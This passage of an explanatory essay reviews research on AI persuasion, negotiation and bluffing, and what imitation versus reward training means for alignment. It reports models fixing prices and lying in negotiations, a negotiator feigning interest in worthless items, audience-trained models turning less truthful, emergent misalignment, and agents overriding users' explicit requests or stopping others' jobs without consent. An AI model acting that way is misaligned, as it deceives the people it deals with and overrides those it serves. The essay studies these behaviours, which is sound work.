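Its expected reward R is then the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best person's:

R(f) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

If three negotiators save their clients £40, £50 and £90 on a typical deal, a model that imitates all three equally saves £60 on average. If the model imitates only the best negotiator, it saves £90 but no more.

The proof assumes that everyone answers every kind of question equally often, but people mostly write about what they know. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, so each scores 60% on an even mixture. If each writes only about their own field, a perfect imitator of their combined writing scores 90% on the mixture. Zhang and colleagues mention that uneven contributions might raise the ceiling, but leave the analysis for later work. The same could happen with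 social knowledge, since hospice nurses write about breaking bad news, police negotiators write about calming people down, and few people have done both jobs.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

The proof also assumes that the network picks its answers at random according to the probabilities it has learned. Developers can change this with a setting called the temperature, τ, which replaces each probability p with

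p^(1/τ) / Σ p^(1/τ)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. As τ approaches zero, the network almost always gives its likeliest answer.

Suppose chess players find the right move 60% of the time in every position and make their mistakes independently. A perfect imitator gives the right move a probability of 0.6. At temperature τ = 1, it plays as well as they do and gets ten moves in a row right about 0.6% of the time. If it always plays its most likely move, it is right every time, as if all the players had voted on each move. Halving the temperature to τ = 0.5 raises the chance of the right move from 60% to 78% if the other 40% is split between one wrong move at 30% and another at 10%.

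Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small networks to predict human chess games written out as text. Each network trained only on games between players up to a certain rating. With the temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. Lowering the temperature improved the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in the average position but by more than 5 in some, as one would expect if it mainly prevented occasional blunders.

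A third network, trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Those players' moves were less varied, so there were fewer scattered mistakes for a vote to remove. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes alone don't explain the difference between a 1,500-rated player and a 2,000-rated one. The stronger player presumably knows things that the weaker one doesn't, and a vote among weaker players can't supply that knowledge. The researchers write that they have shown only the removal of errors, and have no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

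### When people share the same mistake

Voting lowers accuracy wherever most people make the same mistake. Suppose that in a fifth of positions, 60% of players make the same tempting mistake and only 30% find the right move. In the other positions, 60% find the right move. An average player is then right 54% of the time, and a model that always plays its most likely move is right 80% of the time. But the model makes the mistake in every position where most players do, and an opponent who notices can keep creating such positions.

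In social life, people probably make some errors that vary from person to person and some that most people share. If people are tactless in many different ways but tactful in much the same way, a model's most likely reply will be more reliably tactful than any one person's. If most people concede too early when they haggle, the model's most likely reply will also concede too early.

Bluffing is a harder case because there is no single right move to vote for. Suppose good poker players bluff with 30% of their weak hands. A model that has learned this perfectly but always takes the most likely action will never bluff, so its opponents can safely fold whenever it bets. Lowering the temperature would make a good imitator play worse here, just as always choosing the same move would in rock-paper-scissors.

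### Persuasion against experts

The strongest evidence that language models can outdo people at a social task comes from persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), online participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model without being told which, and rated it again. The experts were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and earned more the more they persuaded participants. The table shows how far each group moved participants' ratings compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further the models moved them.

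| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the model that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to be statistically reliable.

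Slowing the models down and shortening their replies had a much larger effect. They normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

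The models' advantage therefore seems to have come mainly from the volume of information. The ceiling argument allows for this, since it limits how good each choice is, not how many a system can make in a quarter of an hour. At human speed, the models were about as persuasive as the best-prepared experts and roughly twice as persuasive as ordinary people, as one might expect from a good imitation of skilled persuaders. *This House Debates AI* reports a similar standing for an older model, Llama 3.1 405B, which won 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters and ranked sixth of 21 contestants.

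### Insight into the listener

A persuader with insight would choose arguments to suit the listener. Argyle (2025) found that neither tailoring an AI's message to its recipient nor letting the recipient discuss it with the AI was much more persuasive than one generic message. In Hackenburg's study, people who said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who had relied on facts. Insight may matter more in manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion because manipulation deceives people and does not give them reasons they can inspect and reject.

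People also respond to a language model differently when they think it is a person. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because many saw no point in arguing with something whose opinion they couldn't change.

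This makes the result with the slowed models harder to interpret, because listeners also found them more human-like and may have resisted them more for that reason. But the number of claims also predicted which human persuaders did best, so the amount of information probably explains much of the difference.

The source of the models' skill is harder to identify. Hackenburg and colleagues prompted six commercial models to persuade without training them to do so, but all six had already been through post-training. The skill may come from human text, which contains a huge number of arguments and the facts used in them. Training on human preferences may also have taught the models to persuade, because it rewards answers that people find convincing.

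### Donations

Knowing many facts helps a system argue about policy, so the researchers also tested fundraising, where they expected facts to help less. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with donations after an unrelated chat, average donations were 6.6 pence higher after talking with a canvasser and 21.3 pence higher after talking with the model.

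The prompt told the model to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Participants rated the model above the canvassers for this, but also for empathy and for getting them to plan their donation. So insight could have played a larger part here than in the policy debates. But participants rated the model higher on every item, so they may have thought well of whoever had convinced them. The researchers did not test a slowed model at fundraising, and they prevented the canvassers from pasting in prepared answers.

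### Persuasion outside a single conversation

Most of the effect on people's views faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversation.

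Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested influence over a longer period with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their opinions moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation.

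This fits the volume explanation, because a chatbot that argues openly can present its whole case at once, while a covert one has to wait for the subject to come up. There is also no sign here that the chatbot could turn weeks of contact into influence. The experiment compared two ways of using a chatbot, so it provides little evidence about how training produces the skill.

Persuading someone also requires getting their attention. This is a large part of a canvasser's job, but experiments leave it out because participants have already agreed to give their attention. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that in one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections, only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to a chatbot's text messages. Of those, 10–20% kept talking to it for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted. The paper gives no response rate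 for human volunteers sending similar texts, so these figures don't show that people would have done better.

### Negotiation and bluffing

Evidence about negotiation is weaker. Someone who changes their mind about a policy in an experiment loses nothing, whereas a buyer who gives way pays more. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced negotiators, among others, might do better than the people they tested. Hua's trained bargainer reached the level of GPT-5.1, but this compares it with another model, not with people. Cicero was less persuasive than people when it played Diplomacy with them, but it dates from 2022.

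The main public contests in bluffing games also match models against each other. Game Arena, a platform created by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, added Werewolf and poker in February 2026. Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf table on 22 January. They could spot players whose votes contradicted their public statements and use the contradiction to win over their teammates. But the ranking depends on which other models take part, and without human players it can't show whether the leaders are better than people.

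OpenAI's o3 won an earlier poker tournament between nine language models by playing the most consistent game, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. Most models played reasonably well but struggled with bluffing. Habitually taking the most likely action would cause this weakness, but the models also made basic arithmetic mistakes, so the cause may have been poor calculation. These models are no longer current. The programs that have beaten champions at poker and Stratego, partly by bluffing, learned through self-play rather than from text.

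### Mathematics and the third route

In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics. They could not have copied the solutions from people, because nobody had solved the problems before. Taking a vote among human attempts would not have produced the solutions either, since a vote can only select an answer that is already common.

If a program can check a model's answers, even correct answers that the model rarely produces become useful. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt in a thousand. In 5,000 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, and a proof-checking program can pick it out from the failures. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful kind of reasoning more common, so the model can solve harder problems. AlphaProof improved this way without an opponent. Where a program can check the answers, a system can therefore surpass people without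 social rivalry in its training.

### Whether anyone can check social success

Some social results are easy to record. The rules of Werewolf determine who won, and a contract states the price. Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion by asking people for their views before and after a conversation. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, does not let them publish most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with the results to train models to persuade.

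But people are slow and expensive checkers. The study paid participants about £12 an hour, so the median 14-minute conversation cost about £2.80. At that rate, 100 million conversations, about as many as the proofs AlphaProof generated, would cost £280 million and take 23 million hours. Each would also provide less reliable information than a proof, because a person's rating can change for reasons unrelated to the persuader. Even with about 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders, the margins of error on the models' lead were about 1.5 points.

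People, unlike a proof checker, learn from a model's repeated attempts. A developer can avoid this by trying each offer on a different customer, but then the model gets no practice with someone who knows its habits.

Choosing what to measure is also difficult. If Hackenburg's models had been rewarded based on people's ratings straight after the conversation, the reward would have reflected almost seven times the effect that remained months later. It would also have rewarded false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could substantially strengthen or weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory, depending on which side the researchers told them to argue. Changes in belief are therefore a fair measure of persuasion, but they don't reliably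 show whether the listener ended up better informed.

Developers can avoid the cost of human participants by having a language model play the listener or judge the conversation. But a model judge may give higher scores than a person would, as GPT-4 did in the SOTOPIA experiment.

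## What each source of social skill means for alignment

Suppose two models negotiate equally honestly in every test. One learned from text how an honest negotiator behaves, and the other learned from rewards that lying is unprofitable. If a lie would gain £1,000 and getting caught would cost £20,000, the second model stays honest while the chance of getting caught is 10%, because the expected cost is £2,000. If the chance falls to 2%, the expected cost is £400, and the second model will lie if it only maximises reward. The first model doesn't make this calculation, but it will lie whenever the character it is writing would.

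The source of a skill matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because knowing the source helps developers predict what a model will do in situations they have not tested.

### Human characters and the assistant

According to *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic, post-training selects and refines one of the many characters a base model can write, called the Assistant. This account of imitation is hopeful because, if it is correct, developers do not have to build a conscience from nothing. Text that shows how people cheat each other also shows guilt, apology and fairness, and developers need to select a character who cares about these things.

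Some of the evidence comes from models' activations. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and others, who found a direction that corresponds to being an AI assistant. The same direction already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional human characters. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence may be biased, because features kept from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones.

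Models also show traits that probably nobody trained into them. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. When researchers wrote the start of a thought in which Claude Opus 4 was hiding its secret goal, the model continued the thought by giving the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI.

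The paperclip example is also a warning, because much fiction about AI offers bad role models. Tice and colleagues, whom Marks's team cites, tested this effect by changing the pretraining data. The finished assistant behaved better when they added more descriptions of well-behaved AI, and worse when they added descriptions of malicious AI. This is unusually direct evidence that pretraining affects a model's conduct as well as its knowledge.

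### Deceit in text and the effects of narrow training

Models also learn deceit from human text. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the job himself. It had David write her a lukewarm reference that ruined her chances. In 2024 Thilo Hagendorff reported that GPT-4 nearly always chose to mislead the other person in simple scenarios where lying would win a prize. He asked for the best strategy, so he tested the model's ability to deceive, not its inclination to.

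A newer case looks more like inclination. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximize a business's profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to cut costs.

Developers can also change a model's character by accident. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and the models began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world, an effect called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain it this way: a malicious character is more likely than a careful one to write insecure code without being asked, so the training makes the model's Assistant more malicious in general.

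The explanation resembles updating on evidence. Suppose the network starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious, and a malicious character is ten times as likely as a helpful one to insert a security flaw. Each example of insecure code multiplies the odds by ten, so the probability rises to about 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three. If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both characters would write it, so the probability stays at 1%. This matches experiments in which models trained on the same code with such requests added did not become broadly misaligned.

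Real training doesn't work exactly like this, and Marks and colleagues think that treating it purely as updating on evidence is too strong. But other researchers found a feature in GPT-4o that largely controlled its emergent misalignment and also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. The bad behaviour seems to draw on characters the model had already learned. Imitation gives developers decent characters to choose from, but it does not determine which character training selects.

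### A negotiator trained first to imitate and then to win

An early experiment at Facebook shows what can happen when training switches from imitation to reward. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 typed negotiations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. The two people valued each item differently, and neither could see the other's values. The whole set was worth 10 points to each person, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

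The researchers first trained a small network to imitate these conversations. They then improved a copy by reinforcement learning, pairing it with the original and rewarding it for its own score. They also tried planning, in which the network drafts ten possible messages, simulates five continuations of each, and sends the message with the best average result. The table gives the network's average score followed by its partner's, counting failed talks as zero.

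| Version | Against the imitator | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement with planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the network's score against the imitator by 1.7 points but lowered its score against people by 0.4. When people made a deal, the toughest version averaged 8.0 points and the imitator averaged 6.2, but many people walked away from the toughest version. They often chose to get nothing rather than give in to a partner that kept rephrasing the same demand. The imitator rarely walked away, so the network had learned a tactic that worked mainly on the imitator.

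The network also learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to it. In one conversation, only the two hats earned it points. It first offered the person the ball in exchange for everything else, including four worthless books. When the person refused, it appeared to compromise by keeping just the hats, and scored the full 10 points to the person's 6. People in the recorded negotiations were mostly honest, so a network that only imitated them would seldom produce misleading messages, but training and planning for reward favoured whatever messages earned more points.

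Lewis and colleagues call this deception and note that deceiving someone requires guessing what they believe. The network may have learned only that large first demands lead to good deals, just as Byrne's young monkey may scream without thinking about its mother's beliefs, but the person is misled in either case.

The network would also open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the human conversations, such words usually came at the end, and the partner seldom haggled afterwards. The researchers suggest that the network used them because it predicted they would get its offer accepted. It had learned a human convention by imitation, and optimizing for a higher score then led it to misuse that convention.

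Its language drifted too. When both partners learned, the conversations moved away from human language, so the researchers kept the partner fixed and added an imitation update after every four reinforcement updates. Even then, the trained network predicted people's messages slightly less well, and its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Part of the increase may reflect different choices about what to say rather than worse English. Modern post-training has a similar effect in long games, where Shapira and colleagues found that base models predicted people better than post-trained models did.

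This network learned only from a few thousand conversations about hats and books. None of them discussed honesty, so the experiment cannot show whether broad pretraining would have restrained the network.

### Winning an audience

Models with broad pretraining and ordinary post-training also became less truthful when developers trained them to win over an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches for real products, statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini played 20 different audience members, who chose between two messages by the same model. The model then trained on the winning messages and, in one version, also learned to predict what the audience had thought of both.

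The headline figures are a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. But the sales and election figures each combine a gain from one training run with a harm from another. The gains measure how far the trained model's share of wins against its original version exceeded 50%, not amounts sold or votes cast. The table reports the runs separately, using the version that learned to predict the audience's thoughts.

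| Task | Model | Wins against original | Untruthful messages before | Untruthful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Untruthful messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. One sales pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description had not mentioned. A post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80. The changes were mostly small in absolute terms, but Qwen's increase on social media would mean about 31,000 extra false posts per million.

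El and Zou simulated the audience and used GPT-4o to judge which messages were untruthful, though they had people check its judgements. They also showed people 925 pairs of sales pitches by Llama, and the trained version's pitch was chosen 56.2% of the time.

The experiment provides less evidence about rivalry than its title suggests, because the model never faced an opponent that was learning to beat it. It learned by imitating only those of its own messages that had worked, whereas pretraining treats successful and failed lies alike. Selecting examples by their success can therefore cause the same problems as training on reward, even when the model learns by imitation. Any developer who trains a model on users' approval runs a similar risk, with or without self-play.

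### Ruthlessness by default

Byrnes (2026), who traces human sociality to innate drives, argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its goals. He starts from the point that random actions would not achieve anything difficult, so a system needs a way to find actions that do. He knows of two relevant methods. The system can imitate people who already know what to do, or it can search for actions that bring about the outcome it prefers.

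Byrnes argues that imitators are not ruthless because the people they imitate mostly are not. But a search will use any means its objective does not penalise. An objective meant to penalise lying in effect penalises getting caught lying. People also pursue outcomes, but their social instincts make them care about others for their own sake. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to give an AI anything equivalent.

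Byrnes does not think that staying with language models solves the problem. People invented science and industry without anyone giving them the data, and he imagines sealing millions of AI systems in a box for thousands of years to see whether they could do the same. They would have to keep learning, and they would need a way to select which new ideas to keep. He thinks only an objective could do this reliably, and that it would gradually erase what the systems had learned from people. If each round of learning replaced 1% of what remained of that inheritance, 37% would be left after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

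One reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objects that a good character would more likely than not survive if developers kept training the model to maintain it. People also learn to pursue difficult goals, and they often notice when a goal has drifted from what they value. On this view, good values affect what the model learns next, so they need not wear away at the same rate as everything else.

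Another commenter argues that human ancestors became kind because they had to seem like good allies, and that similar selection could work on AI. Pretending to care about friends takes constant effort, and friends tend to notice. Developers can watch an AI much more closely than friends watch each other and test how it behaves in invented situations. Byrnes answers that a ruthless agent can act just like a kind one as long as kindness benefits it, so selection on behaviour cannot favour the kind one. His answer holds only if nobody can read the AI's internal states.

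That assumption matters because, if training and testing look only at behaviour, developers cannot distinguish the two negotiators from the start of this section until dishonesty is unlikely to be detected. If researchers can find out what a model represents when it chooses to be honest, they may be able to tell earlier. Byrnes himself thinks there is probably a way to build powerful but kind AI.

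He also claimed in February 2026 that language models owe almost all their abilities to pretraining. AI systems have since solved famous problems in mathematics, which makes this claim harder to defend. But if more of language models' abilities now come from training with rewards, his warning applies to them more directly than he expected.

### Well-behaved agents in groups

A model can have a decent character and still work badly with others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average.

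The agents could not meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if everyone else was discharged. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

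The records of the sepsis runs suggest that no agent took responsibility for the whole program. Teams less often tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, or tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap across models. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and give one programmer authority over the safety of the whole system.

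People in groups also fail this way, so the models could have learned the failure from text. Srinivasan and colleagues mention another possible cause, that training teaches agents to follow their instructions closely and stay within their assigned task.

The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* shared a goal, but *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user. In one setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents that could message each other achieved 30%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, but Opus 5 agents never did. In another setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and at least one agent overrode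 a user's explicit request in 65–77% of team runs.

The single agent could see every request, so some of the gap comes from scattered information rather than poor cooperation. No human teams were tested. But agents often failed even when they had the information they needed. When Opus 5 agents at a simulated clinic failed to book urgent patients, the agent responsible had all the relevant facts in most of the harder cases. Clear instructions to book such patients the same day and act on what they heard raised the team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a single agent without those instructions.

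These remedies show that the models could already cooperate much better than they did. That weakens the case that they need multi-agent training to acquire the skill, but such training might still make them use it without a reminder. Paliskara and colleagues suggest training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users, because agents belonging to strangers may meet without a team leader or good instructions.

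Practice may be most useful for social situations that human text rarely covers. One example is coordinating with copies of oneself, which people never have to do and which Marks and colleagues list among the traits that rarely appear in fiction. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows the difficulty. Nine copies of a model each chose between two options, and with some models all nine chose the same one. Giving each copy a different number, and so a reason to choose differently, raised one model's average number of completed tasks from 6.00 to 7.25. Giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12.

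The reward in such training would matter as much as the practice. An agent rewarded only for serving its own user has little reason to rescue someone else's booking. Rewarding it for the group's result would give it a reason, though it might still learn habits that work only with copies of itself.

### When one model has both kinds of training

Today's leading models have been trained through both imitation and competition, so this distinction can't be used to sort them into safe and unsafe models. When Opus 4.6 fixed prices, it may have been playing the kind of ruthless trader often found in human text, or rewards may have taught it to put results first. Developers could address the first cause by giving the model a better character, but to address the second they would have to change what they reward.

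Post-training can also affect how a model predicts the user's words. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message about a coin flip. Heads meant that the assistant would solve a problem about dice, and tails that it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Over many versions of the test, the base model gave the two outcomes about equal chances, so the Assistant's preferences apparently influenced the post-trained model's predictions of the coin flip.

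A leak like this is harmless, but it means that understanding the Assistant's character may not be enough to predict everything the model does. Marks and colleagues are unsure how well their account will hold as reinforcement learning grows. They saw no sign that it became less useful during 2025, when post-training expanded greatly. However, they note that programs that learned Go from random weights pursue their goal without drawing on any human character. Enough reinforcement learning, they suggest, might also give a language model goals that don't come from any character.

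Keeping a model close to human behaviour while it learns from rewards, as Diplodocus's training did in Diplomacy, should limit such changes. It would have made tricks like the false "Deal" less likely. But it preserves human faults along with human norms. Cicero, which only imitated people's messages, still broke some of its promises.
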